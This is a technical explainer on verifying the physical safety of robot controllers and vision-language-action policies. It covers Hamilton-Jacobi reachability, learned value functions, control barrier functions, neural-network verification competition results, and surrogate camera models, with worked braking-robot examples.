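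Analysts can also work backwards from failure for one fixed policy, which gives a different set, the states from which that policy fails. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, did this for a neural network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft by camera. They computed the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. The same steering rule failed from fewer states when it used perfect position estimates instead of the network's, so the aircraft could have stayed on the runway from some of the original starting states, and the network's errors caused those failures.

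### A braking robot

Suppose a robot drives straight toward an obstacle at distance d and speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a metres per second squared. Without the reaction delay and margin in Or's formula, the stopping distance under full braking is v²/(2a), so the safe set is

d ≥ v²/(2a)

A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, and 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second.

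A formula for the safe set is easy to find when braking is the only sensible response. But a six-joint arm could slow down, swerve or fold its elbow, and the best choice differs from state to state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after a type of partial differential equation, computes the best response and the safe set together.

### The value function

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial on the method, which starts from a failure function ℓ(x), where x is the physical state. The function is negative inside the failure region and positive outside it, and engineers usually set its magnitude to the distance from the region's edge. For the braking robot, ℓ = d. For an arm that must stay 0.3 metres from a person, ℓ = d − 0.3.

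The value function V(x, τ) is the worst margin the robot will meet in the next τ seconds, under the best control and the worst disturbance:

V(x, τ) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ during the next τ seconds

If V is at least zero at a state, the robot can start there and stay out of the failure region for τ seconds. In signal temporal logic, V is the best robustness score any controller can guarantee from that state.

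To compute V, the software covers the state space with a grid of points. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes the procedure: set V equal to ℓ at every point, then step backward in time until the values stop changing. In discrete time, each step replaces V(x) with

min( ℓ(x), max over u, min over w, of V(next state) )

where u is the control and w the disturbance. The new value is the smaller of the present margin and the best margin the robot can still secure from the next state.

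For the braking robot at 0.2 metres and 1 metre per second, with steps of 0.1 seconds and no disturbance, the value with no time remaining is 0.20. The first update lowers it to 0.11, the distance that remains after 0.1 seconds of full braking. Further updates give 0.04, −0.01, −0.04 and −0.05. The state leaves the safe set at the third update, and the value settles at −0.05 because the robot is 5 centimetres short of the 0.25 metres it needs to stop.

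In continuous time, the update becomes a variational inequality, an equation that combines two conditions:

min{ ℓ(x) − V, H − ∂V/∂τ } = 0

H = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

Here f gives the rate of change of the state, and the gradient ∇V shows how the value varies with each state variable. Neither term in the first line may be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the first term is zero, the worst moment is now. If the second is zero, the worst moment may lie ahead, and the best control keeps the value from falling until then.

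For the braking robot, the values settle at V = d − v²/(2a). The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so

∇V · f = −v − (v/a)u

This is largest at u = −a, where it equals zero. Full braking is therefore the safest action, and it holds the worst margin constant. For an arm, the safest torques are likewise those that maximise ∇V · f. The calculation produces an emergency controller along with the safe set.

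### How disturbances enlarge the unsafe set

Suppose a slippery floor can reduce the robot's braking by up to 0.5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, braking falls from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance at 1 metre per second grows from 0.25 to 0.33 metres. States between those two distances move from the safe set to the unsafe one, although the robot would stop in time on a dry floor.

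Bansal and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which one player chooses the control and the other the disturbance. The second player may respond instantly to the first because a worst-case guarantee must cover whichever disturbance is worst for the control the robot applies. The floor, for example, doesn't have to actually react to the robot.

The effect is much larger if the obstacle is a person who may approach at 1.6 metres per second. A robot that can only stop then has no safe states, because the person can walk into it after it has stopped. If the robot can also back away at 1.6 metres per second, with the same acceleration limit, it must first cancel a closing speed of 2.6 metres per second, which takes 2.6²/4 = 1.69 metres. The engineers could instead relax the envelope and require only that the robot stand still before any contact. It then needs 1.05 metres, of which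 0.25 is for its own braking and 0.8 is for the person's approach during the half-second this takes.

These distances also assume that the robot knows its exact state, an assumption that *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) examines.

### Why grids stop at about six variables

With 100 grid points per variable, each further variable multiplies the number of cells by 100. The table assumes four bytes per cell.

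| System | State variables | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking robot | 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| Rigid body in a plane, two copies | 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| Six-joint arm | 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |
| Seven-joint arm | 14 | 10²⁸ | 40,000 trillion terabytes |

A coarser grid helps little. With ten points per variable, the grid for the seven-joint arm still has 10¹⁴ cells, and each cell spans about 36 degrees of a joint that turns full circle. Modeling contact with objects or a person's position would add more variables. Jang and Xiao (2026) put the practical limit for grid solvers at six state variables in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*.

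### Splitting the system into parts

Some systems can be split into smaller ones that are analysed separately. If ten state variables split into two groups of four and one of two, the grids need about 200 million cells in total instead of 10²⁰. Bansal and colleagues describe exact decompositions of this kind for quadrotors with six and ten state variables, including cases where the parts share some variables.

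An exact decomposition preserves the safety guarantee, but few systems have the necessary structure. In an arm, for example, accelerating one joint exerts forces on the others. The analyst can instead treat the variables missing from each subsystem as disturbances, which keeps the result conservative. This makes the safe set smaller, because the calculation must allow for the worst motion of the neighbouring joints, including combinations of motions that could never occur together. With strong coupling, the safe set could be empty.

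Computing a separate value function for each obstacle and taking the smallest value can classify an unsafe state as safe. Suppose an arm can avoid a person by swerving left and a wall by swerving right, but has no path that avoids both. Each value is positive, so the smallest is too, and the method classifies the state as safe. Jang and Xiao tested this method on a simulated car. Even with accurate values for each obstacle, it misclassified states in every setting with several obstacles, and the car collided in 1.3% of runs in scenes with dead ends.

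### Learning the value function

DeepReach, a method from 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value. The training program picks random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the variational inequality there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training requires no solutions computed on a grid, and memory use does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a learned value function for a simulated six-joint Kuka arm that carries coffee past obstacles, a problem with 12 state variables.

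The method no longer provides a worst-case guarantee, because the error never reaches zero everywhere. Where the learned value is too high, the network can classify an unsafe state as safe. Jang and Xiao show that ordinary training favours this mistake. The true value function has kinks where the safest action switches, for example from swerving left to swerving right. Jang and Xiao prove that, in problems without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation everywhere except at such kinks can lie above the true value but never below it.

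A remedy is to train for an inequality instead. Let W be a candidate value function with two properties:

1. W ≤ ℓ at every state and time.
2. H − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0, with H computed from the gradient of W.

Every state with W ≥ 0 is then safe. If the robot starts there and always takes the action that maximises ∇W · f, W never falls. The true margin ℓ is at least as large as W, so it never becomes negative.

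The braking robot, whose real braking limit is 2, shows how the inequality exposes an error. If an engineer assumes a limit of 1.5, the candidate is W = d − v²/3. The second condition gives v/3, which is positive, so it holds. At 1 metre per second, this candidate requires 0.33 metres, more than the robot needs. If the engineer assumes 2.5, the candidate is W = d − v²/5, which requires only 0.2 metres at that speed. The condition then gives −v/5, which is negative, so the engineer can detect the violation without knowing the true value function.

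Jang and Xiao build the first property into the network's output and train for the second. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) do the same in *ConDR* and add a safety margin to the second condition. They tested systems with 3 to 13 state variables, some with disturbances. Two earlier methods violated the required inequalities on 25% to 52% of sampled states, while ConDR violated them on 1% to 3%.

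That is a large improvement but not a guarantee. In one test, Givens and colleagues simulated one aircraft pursuing another from starting states they had verified as safe. ConDR's controller still allowed collisions in 7.8% of runs against a learned pursuer, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach and 16% with no safety filter. Jang and Xiao's car had no collisions in nine obstacle settings, but they don't claim formal soundness because they checked the second condition only by testing. They leave a proof for future work and cite other researchers' work on formally verified value functions and error bounds.

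Moving obstacles create a further problem because each new layout has its own safe set. In Jang and Xiao's tests, DeepReach needed 10 to 48 minutes of training per layout, which is far too long for a bench where people and parts keep moving. Jang and Xiao's own network takes nearby obstacles as input, and takes at most 10 milliseconds to set up for a new layout. However, it represents obstacles as discs or spheres, and its largest example is a quadrotor with ten state variables.

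In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report learned value functions for systems with up to 80 state variables. The 80-variable system is an artificial network of coupled variables that breaks into simpler parts, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a robot arm. Feng and colleagues also warn that their sampling scales poorly to high-dimensional tasks with much contact, and that their method is unsuitable for dexterous manipulation because it uses only the extreme values of each control.

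High average accuracy can also hide mistakes at the boundary, where a safety filter must decide whether to intervene. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a 40-variable version of the same network, whose correct boundary is known. For the method with the best overall scores, only 0.25% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe. Yet its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72% of the two-dimensional slices examined, and was missing on 9%. The paper's own method reduced those figures to 27% and zero, but 3% of the states it classified as safe were unsafe.

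All the methods above start from known physical states. Some researchers instead learn value functions on image features, as in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026).

### Correcting a learned safe set with samples

Engineers can test a learned safe set and recover a statistical guarantee. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from the set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the k runs that fail. They then choose ε so that

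Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. With confidence of at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. For k = 0 and β = 0.05, this gives the earlier bound for clean trials.

In a simulation of three cars with nine state variables in total, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the learned set was safe. Engineers can raise this figure by accepting only states whose learned value exceeds some positive threshold, which makes the set smaller. For the three cars, the safe set covered 56% of the state space with a 99.999% guarantee and 81% with a 99.974% guarantee.

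Feng and colleagues used the same kind of test on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables that must fly through a gate. They verified a safe set covering 3.65% of the state space, with a violation rate of at most 1%, while two competing methods yielded no verifiable set. The percentage is small partly because most random starting states would lead to failure whatever the controller did.

The correction does not guarantee that any particular state in the set is safe. The 0.021% of the set that may be unsafe could consist of states in which the robot is moving fast near obstacles, and a policy that favors speed might enter those states in every shift. Random samples from the whole set would rarely include them. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, so their percentages apply to the simulated dynamics without such disturbances.

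### Control barrier functions

Engineers who need only some safe set, rather than the largest one, can use a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) that is non-negative only inside the envelope. At every state where h ≥ 0, the robot must have an available control u that satisfies

∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

where γ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robot always obeys the inequality, h stays at or above its initial value times e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

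For the braking robot, h = d − v²/(2a) works. At 0.5 metres from the obstacle and 1 metre per second, with a = 2, h is 0.25. The inequality becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 2, the robot must decelerate by at least 1 metre per second squared. With γ = 4 it may hold its speed, and with γ = 8 it may accelerate at its full 2 metres per second squared. A larger γ therefore makes the filter intervene later, but at h = 0 all three settings require full braking. If the control enters the equations of motion linearly, the filter can find the permitted control closest to the policy's proposal by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly.

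Finding a valid h is the hard part. Distance alone, h = d, is not valid because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the control, so braking cannot immediately affect the inequality. At 5 centimetres and 1 metre per second with γ = 2, the inequality requires −1 ≥ −0.1, which is false however hard the robot brakes. A valid h must account for the robot's braking distance. For an arm, it must do so for every combination of joint angles and speeds, within the torque limits and with all obstacles present at once.

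As Givens and colleagues point out, someone must supply or learn a barrier function before using it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a systematic way to get one, because an exact value function satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is smooth. *CN-CBF* (2026) uses converged value functions as training targets for neural barrier functions, but this again requires either heavy computation on a grid or a learned value function with errors. For systems with polynomial equations, Jang and Xiao point to sum-of-squares programming, which searches for a polynomial that provably satisfies the required inequalities. The resulting safe set may be smaller than the true one, but the guarantee covers every state in it.

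## How far are today's tools from a vision-language-action policy?

Verification tools can prove that a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches and holds its target altitude under a neural controller of about 200 neurons. They can also prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only outside a control loop. No tool has come close to verifying a whole VLA policy in closed loop. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) describe such policies as far beyond the reach of existing verifiers, and verify only a small final module with 32 units per layer.

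Two yearly competitions show where the limits lie. ARCH-COMP covers closed loops with small controllers, and VNN-COMP covers much larger networks in isolation.

### Small controllers in closed loop

In 2026, four tools attempted ARCH-COMP's 12 neural-control benchmarks. The largest systems, a quadrotor and an airplane, have 12 state variables, as many as a six-joint arm. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no controller has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The controllers take physical quantities as input, not camera images. The time horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds, and none of the equations of motion includes contact.

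The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof on some of the harder tasks. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227 s, smaller initial set | unknown | – |
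| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, training for verifiability | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

The quadrotor is the only 12-variable system that any tool verified, because the airplane's controller violates its specification. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to verify the quadrotor and split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting positions varied by 4 millimetres either way instead of 40 centimetres. The starting velocities were narrowed by the same factor, which left an initial set with a trillionth of the original volume.

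The docking task has linear equations of motion and a third as many variables, yet it remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could verify a version of the task with half the range of starting velocities.

On the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the 10-second horizon. CORA verified it only when each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the reachable sets grow. A VLA policy could have an advantage here, since π0.7 starts only 20 to 34 chunks in 10 seconds. But the policy doesn't use new images to correct the motion within a chunk, so the effect of a disturbance can grow until the next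 chunk starts.

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA verified one about 180 times faster than the other because that controller was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. The difficulty of a proof can therefore depend more on the values of the weights than on their number.

The fourth tool, immrax, analyses a slightly different problem, in which the controller responds continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This can change the result, as it did for a pendulum controller that the other three tools verified but immrax found to violate its specification. A proof that assumes idealised timing could be similarly misleading for a policy that may act on an image 0.7 seconds old.

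### Large networks in isolation

VNN-COMP problems are simpler but involve larger networks. Each problem specifies a network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, for example that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given photograph. The verifier checks the property once, and the network's output doesn't affect any later input.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 25 benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like those described earlier with systematic splitting on a graphics processor.

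| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Residual image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

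The vision transformers are the closest in design to a VLA policy and among the smallest networks in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved the lowest share of their problems. They have two or three layers and classify 32-by-32-pixel images. The verifier must show that the label stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Even for this task, the proposers simplified the networks' normalisation.

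The solve rates for the VGG16 and transformer problems are not directly comparable. The proposers removed transformer problems that a basic method could easily solve or where an attack found a counterexample. Some VGG16 problems also allow only a single pixel to change, so almost the whole input is fixed. In 2026, verifiers had an average of 20 minutes for each VGG16 problem and 100 seconds for each transformer problem.

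π0.7 has 36 times as many parameters as VGG16 and about 66,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. Its four current images contain 16 times as many numbers as a VGG16 input and 784 times as many as a transformer input.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, which reused VGG16 and the vision transformers. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. AI may therefore make verifiers much quicker to build. In a January 2026 tutorial, the competition's website, VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists VLA models as a reason to verify networks, but none of the 30 benchmarks in 2026 is a VLA policy.

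Verifiers also make mistakes. One benchmark in 2025 consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so "verified" was always the wrong answer. NeuralSAT returned "verified" 12 times and CORA 18 times. Because of rounding, an input can also violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, which no robot's processor performs. A proof for a deployed policy would need to cover the rounding errors of the actual chip.

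### Why parameter count misleads

The number of parameters largely determines how much computation it takes to propagate one set through a network, but it is a poor guide to how tight the resulting bounds will be or how many pieces the verifier will need to split the set into.

The number of inputs that vary matters more than the number of parameters. If a lattice network has two inputs, halving the range of each ten times gives about a million squares, which a computer can check one by one. A vision transformer with 3,072 inputs has 2³⁰⁷² pieces after each range is halved once, far more than any computer could check. This helps explain why a network with 67 million parameters can be easier to verify than one with 68,000.

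Wider input ranges also make a proof harder. In MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robotics, the network must still recognise an object after the camera moves by about 10 micrometres or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The tool PyRAT solved all 100 problems in 2025. But a camera on a gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 15 centimetres during a 0.3-second chunk, about 15,000 times as far as the camera moves in MetaRoom.

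Wider ranges make more ReLUs unstable, meaning that their input can be either positive or negative. As explained earlier, each unstable ReLU adds error or forces a split. The same function can have many unstable ReLUs or none. For example,

x = 2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x)

holds for every x. If x lies between 1 and 3, both ReLUs are unstable. Bounding each with its own pair of parallel lines gives a range of 0.5 to 3.5, although the formula does nothing except return x. A benchmark called ReluSplitter makes this kind of change to existing networks, adding unstable neurons without changing what the network computes. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 171 of its 220 problems, and the next-best tool solved 77.

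Training can reduce the number of unstable neurons in networks, but it often makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that had been trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 problems. For changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, it timed out on 6.6% of problems for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. For networks trained for changes four times as large, it timed out on only 1.3% of problems, but their accuracy on unaltered images was about 57%, compared with 84% to 85% for the networks trained for smaller changes.

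Errors compound with depth. If each layer made the computed range 10% too wide, the range would be 1.3 times its true width after three layers and 21 times after 32. Real networks do not add error so evenly, but the calculation shows why results for two-layer transformers are weak evidence about deep ones. The control loop adds further depth, because each new chunk requires another pass through the policy, starting from the looser set that the previous pass produced.

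### Attention, normalisation and tokens

VLA policies rely on attention, which lets each part of the input draw on the others. The network divides an image into patches. For a given patch it computes a score sⱼ for every patch j, and turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

This function is called softmax. The weights are positive and add up to one. The output is the weighted average Σ wⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ holds the information from patch j.

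Suppose two patches have scores between −1 and 1. Each softmax weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Interval arithmetic treats the numerator and denominator as independent and gives an upper bound of 3.7, although no weight can exceed one. Even with the correct range for each weight, a verifier can fail to enforce the constraint that the weights add up to one. If both patches have the value 10, their weighted average is exactly 10, but treating the weights as independent gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6.

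The attention scores and the weighted average also involve products of two uncertain quantities. Linear bounds on these products, and on the exponentials in softmax, leave some error. A verifier can split a ReLU at zero into two exactly linear pieces, but softmax stays curved however finely it is split.

Verification also takes more work as the number of patches grows. The competition's transformers divide an image into 4 or 16 patches. Four images at π0.7's resolution would give 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a common size. Comparing them all with one another takes about 17 million scores each time, versus a few hundred in the competition's networks.

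Layer normalisation, which most transformers use in some form, subtracts the mean of each patch's features and divides by their standard deviation. With only two features, the larger always becomes 1 and the smaller −1. If one feature is zero and the other lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the output can jump from −1 to 1. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of features, and their true spread rarely comes near zero. But after several layers of loose bounds, the verifier may be unable to rule out a spread near zero, and its bounds then become enormous. The networks in the transformer benchmark use batch normalisation instead, which has a fixed mean and standard deviation after training and is therefore linear.

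Verifying a policy that outputs tokens also requires proving which token it selects. The nearest equivalent in ARCH-COMP is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that chooses among nine climb or descent instructions. CROWN-Reach bounds all nine scores and checks that the system selects the same instruction for every state in the set. If it could select either of two instructions, the analysis would have to follow both.

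If a policy writes each command as seven tokens and each token could take either of two values, there are 128 possible commands. Each token also affects the next, so the verifier has to run the branches through the network separately. Where the candidates are neighbouring speeds, it can merge them into one slightly wider range. It can't do this for the subtask text that π0.7 receives, because two candidate words could lead to opposite motions.

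### Noise and repeated flow steps

A policy that generates motion from noise takes that noise as an additional input. For an arm with six joints and a gripper, a chunk of 50 commands requires 350 random numbers. To contain all 350 in 99.9% of chunks, a box must allow each number to range from about −4.7 to 4.7. A robot generating 12,000 chunks an hour would still draw noise outside the box about 12 times an hour.

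Developers can solve this by having the software redraw any number that falls outside the range. The proof then covers every run, though the policy changes slightly. The box is still much too large. Its corners lie about 88 units from the centre, while a ball of radius 21 contains 99.9% of noise samples. A tool that can use a ball has far fewer impossible cases to cover. Using the same noise sample every time removes the problem entirely, and the policy then gives a single action chunk for each set of inputs.

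The flow steps create a separate difficulty. A well-trained flow should move widely scattered noise toward a narrow set of useful motions, so the computed set should shrink. Dependency error would make it grow instead, and Huang and colleagues avoid that error by using shared symbols. But in a real policy a large network computes the correction, and each of π0.7's five passes adds relaxation error that shared symbols cannot cancel.

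### Must a generative policy produce some unsafe actions?

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that the trouble lies partly in the policies themselves. They use "action hallucination" for an action that breaks a physical constraint, such as a path through a solid object. Their main results assume that the policy knows the physical state perfectly, so bad perception cannot be the cause.

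Their main argument concerns a robot that can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right. Some noise samples make the policy go left, and others right. The policy's output changes continuously with the noise, so gradually changing a "left" sample into a "right" one must at some point produce a path through the island. Nearby samples produce similar paths, so the probability of a path through the island is above zero, and would remain so with more data or a larger network.

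Soh and Lim also give a lower bound on the probability. For two equally likely routes, and ignoring very rare noise samples, it works out as

P(unsafe) ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1

where 2W is the width of the gap between the two groups of safe actions, L is the most the action can change per unit of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is 0.2 metres wide and L is 1 metre per unit, at least 8% of the actions are unsafe. With L = 10 the minimum falls to 0.8%. Reaching one in a million would take an L of about 80,000. Soh and Lim trained diffusion and flow-matching models on data with several separate groups of valid actions, and the rate of invalid actions rose roughly in line with the number of groups.

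If this argument applies to a policy, some noise produces an unsafe action, so a worst-case proof over all noise must fail even with better tools. A larger L makes such actions rarer but also makes the network's output harder to bound tightly.

However, the argument depends on the safe actions forming separate groups, which is less common for short chunks than for whole routes. A robot that can stop in time can safely go left or right at any speed down to a standstill, so its safe actions form a continuous path from one route to the other. At 0.5 metres per second, a 0.3-second chunk covers only 15 centimetres, so even driving straight at an island a metre away is safe for that long. The argument is strongest when a robot moves too fast to stop, or when a policy commits to a whole trajectory at once.

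The policy must also use both routes from the same state. A safety envelope doesn't require the diversity that Soh and Lim say is lost when a policy always goes left. Fixing the noise sample likewise leaves one action per state. The conflict could still reappear if the policy goes left from one position and right from another close by.

Contact raises a different problem because tasks such as inserting a peg into a hole leave the robot only a very thin set of valid actions. If three directions of motion need precision, halving the tolerance means that the policy must concentrate its actions eight times as densely. Soh and Lim prove that a flow-matching policy can do this only by strongly compressing the noise space. But the required number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so this barrier is not absolute. For example, if each step can at most halve distances and three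 of six directions need precision, making the tolerance ten times tighter adds about 1.7 steps to the minimum.

Soh and Lim suggest ways around these barriers. The policy could make a discrete choice between left and right before generating the motion, or a separate controller could move each proposed action to the nearest valid one. Their results therefore show limits on what a continuous generator can do alone, but do not show that a robot containing one must be unsafe.

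### What faster hardware would change

Faster computers would help most where the work divides into independent pieces. CROWN-Reach's 1,024 quadrotor pieces could run in parallel on a larger machine, and many of the vision-transformer problems might be solved with more than 100 seconds of computing. More memory would also help, because the largest graphics processor available in VNN-COMP has 24 gigabytes and π0.7's weights alone would take up 20 gigabytes at 32 bits each.

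The bounds need far more memory than the weights. Suppose a layer stores 2,048 numbers for each of 4,096 patches, or 8.4 million in total. Recording how every one depends on each of the 2.4 million image values takes 20 trillion coefficients, or about 80 terabytes. A large cluster could hold that for one layer, but the bounds might still be too loose to prove anything.

Extra speed helps much less when the number of pieces grows exponentially. A computer a thousand times faster can split about ten more unstable neurons in the same time, and a large policy may have millions. Similarly, JuliaReach's developers made it two to three and a half times faster on several ARCH-COMP benchmarks between 2025 and 2026, but the returning tools' verified, falsified and unknown results stayed essentially the same.

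Faster chips would also let a robot generate and check more candidate actions before it moves, but each extra candidate is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. By Soh and Lim's bound, if the checker wrongly accepts 0.1% of invalid actions and the robot tries up to 100 candidates, the chance of executing an invalid one could be as high as 10%.

More computing power cannot verify a policy that produces unsafe actions, or supply the missing models of friction, contact and the camera. A suitable camera model could help more than any new chip. If a formula gave every pixel in terms of the arm's 12 state variables, the record for one layer would start with 12 coefficients per number instead of 2.4 million, and would shrink from 80 terabytes to 0.4 gigabytes.

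## Can a model of the camera be put inside the proof?

Nobody has a formula that gives a real camera's pixels in terms of the robot's state, and proving safety for every possible image is too strict a requirement. Even an 8-by-16-pixel grey image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Nearly all of them look like static, and some would probably make the network output a dangerous command. The analyst wants to cover only the images the robot could take, but nobody can write down that set in terms of pixels.

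The small pixel changes in the image-classifier benchmarks describe camera motion poorly, because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, some from black to white. Suppose a black pole one pixel wide could stand in any of ten columns of a white image. Each pixel in those columns could then be black or white. A verifier that bounds the pixels separately allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns in each row, but only ten of them match a possible position of the pole.

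### A network in place of the camera

A surrogate camera is a model that maps the physical state to an image. Joined to the policy, it gives

action = policy(g(s, z))

where g is the surrogate, s the state, and z a few extra numbers that represent whatever else affects the picture. The image becomes an intermediate layer of one larger network with few inputs, and the tools for controllers that read physical quantities apply again.

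Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried this on an aircraft that steers along a runway using a wing camera. Their surrogate for the camera was a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator that produces an image for a given state is trained against a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The "real" images were 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator took the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two random numbers meant to capture other differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the controller therefore gave a network with four inputs instead of 128.

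Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. They started from every position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre line and stayed there.

This proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how well these match the training images, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce to each training image. Their recall metric is the share of training images that have a match within a chosen distance. This metric exposed one generator that could produce only the stretches of runway between the dashes. But it can't detect conditions missing from the training images, so if nobody collected pictures of a wet runway,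 the generator's inability to produce one would not lower its score.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) next improved the proof itself in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They found that the earlier method lost accuracy by bounding the steering command separately from the state, which is the dependency problem again, and by rounding the result outward to whole cells after every step. They composed the equations of motion with the surrogate and the controller, then unrolled two or three control periods into one large network so they could round less often. For the aircraft, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs.

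Rounding matters even more for their other example, a car that must stop behind a stationary vehicle. Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A car in the slowest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a control period of 0.05 seconds, but rounding outward adds the whole neighbouring cell. The computed set therefore comes 0.6 metres closer each time and reaches the other vehicle within about five seconds. They proved no cells safe with one period per proof step, 384 with two, and 2,669 with three. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells, leaving 3,868 undecided. Unrolling further was impractical because each period adds another copy of both networks.

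Halving the controller's update rate to ten times a second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, while the number of cells with failures rose by only 1.7%.

### Removing the random inputs

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that the random inputs do more harm than good in a proof. The inputs have no physical meaning, so the analyst can't tell which values correspond to real conditions and must allow a wide range. As a result, the verifier includes images at every step that the camera would never take. The paper's deterministic world model (November 2026 version) has no random inputs and generates exactly one image for each state.

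The model takes the two state variables that affect the picture, such as a cart's position and the angle of the pole balanced on it. Six layers expand them into a grey image of 96 by 96 pixels, and a four-layer controller turns the image into one command. A set therefore passes through 10 layers per step, or 200 over the 20 steps that Geng and colleagues verify. They test the method on four simulated tasks: balancing the pole, driving a car up a hill, swinging a pendulum upright, and braking behind a stopped vehicle.

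A model with so few inputs can't reproduce every pixel accurately, so the training favours the pixels that affect the controller. To find them, the program slides a blank patch over each image and records how much the command changes. Pixels get more weight in the image error when covering them changes the command more. This is the saliency-weighted loss. A control-consistency loss also penalises the difference between the commands for the drawn image and the real one:

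loss = weighted image error + λ · (command for drawn image − command for real image)²

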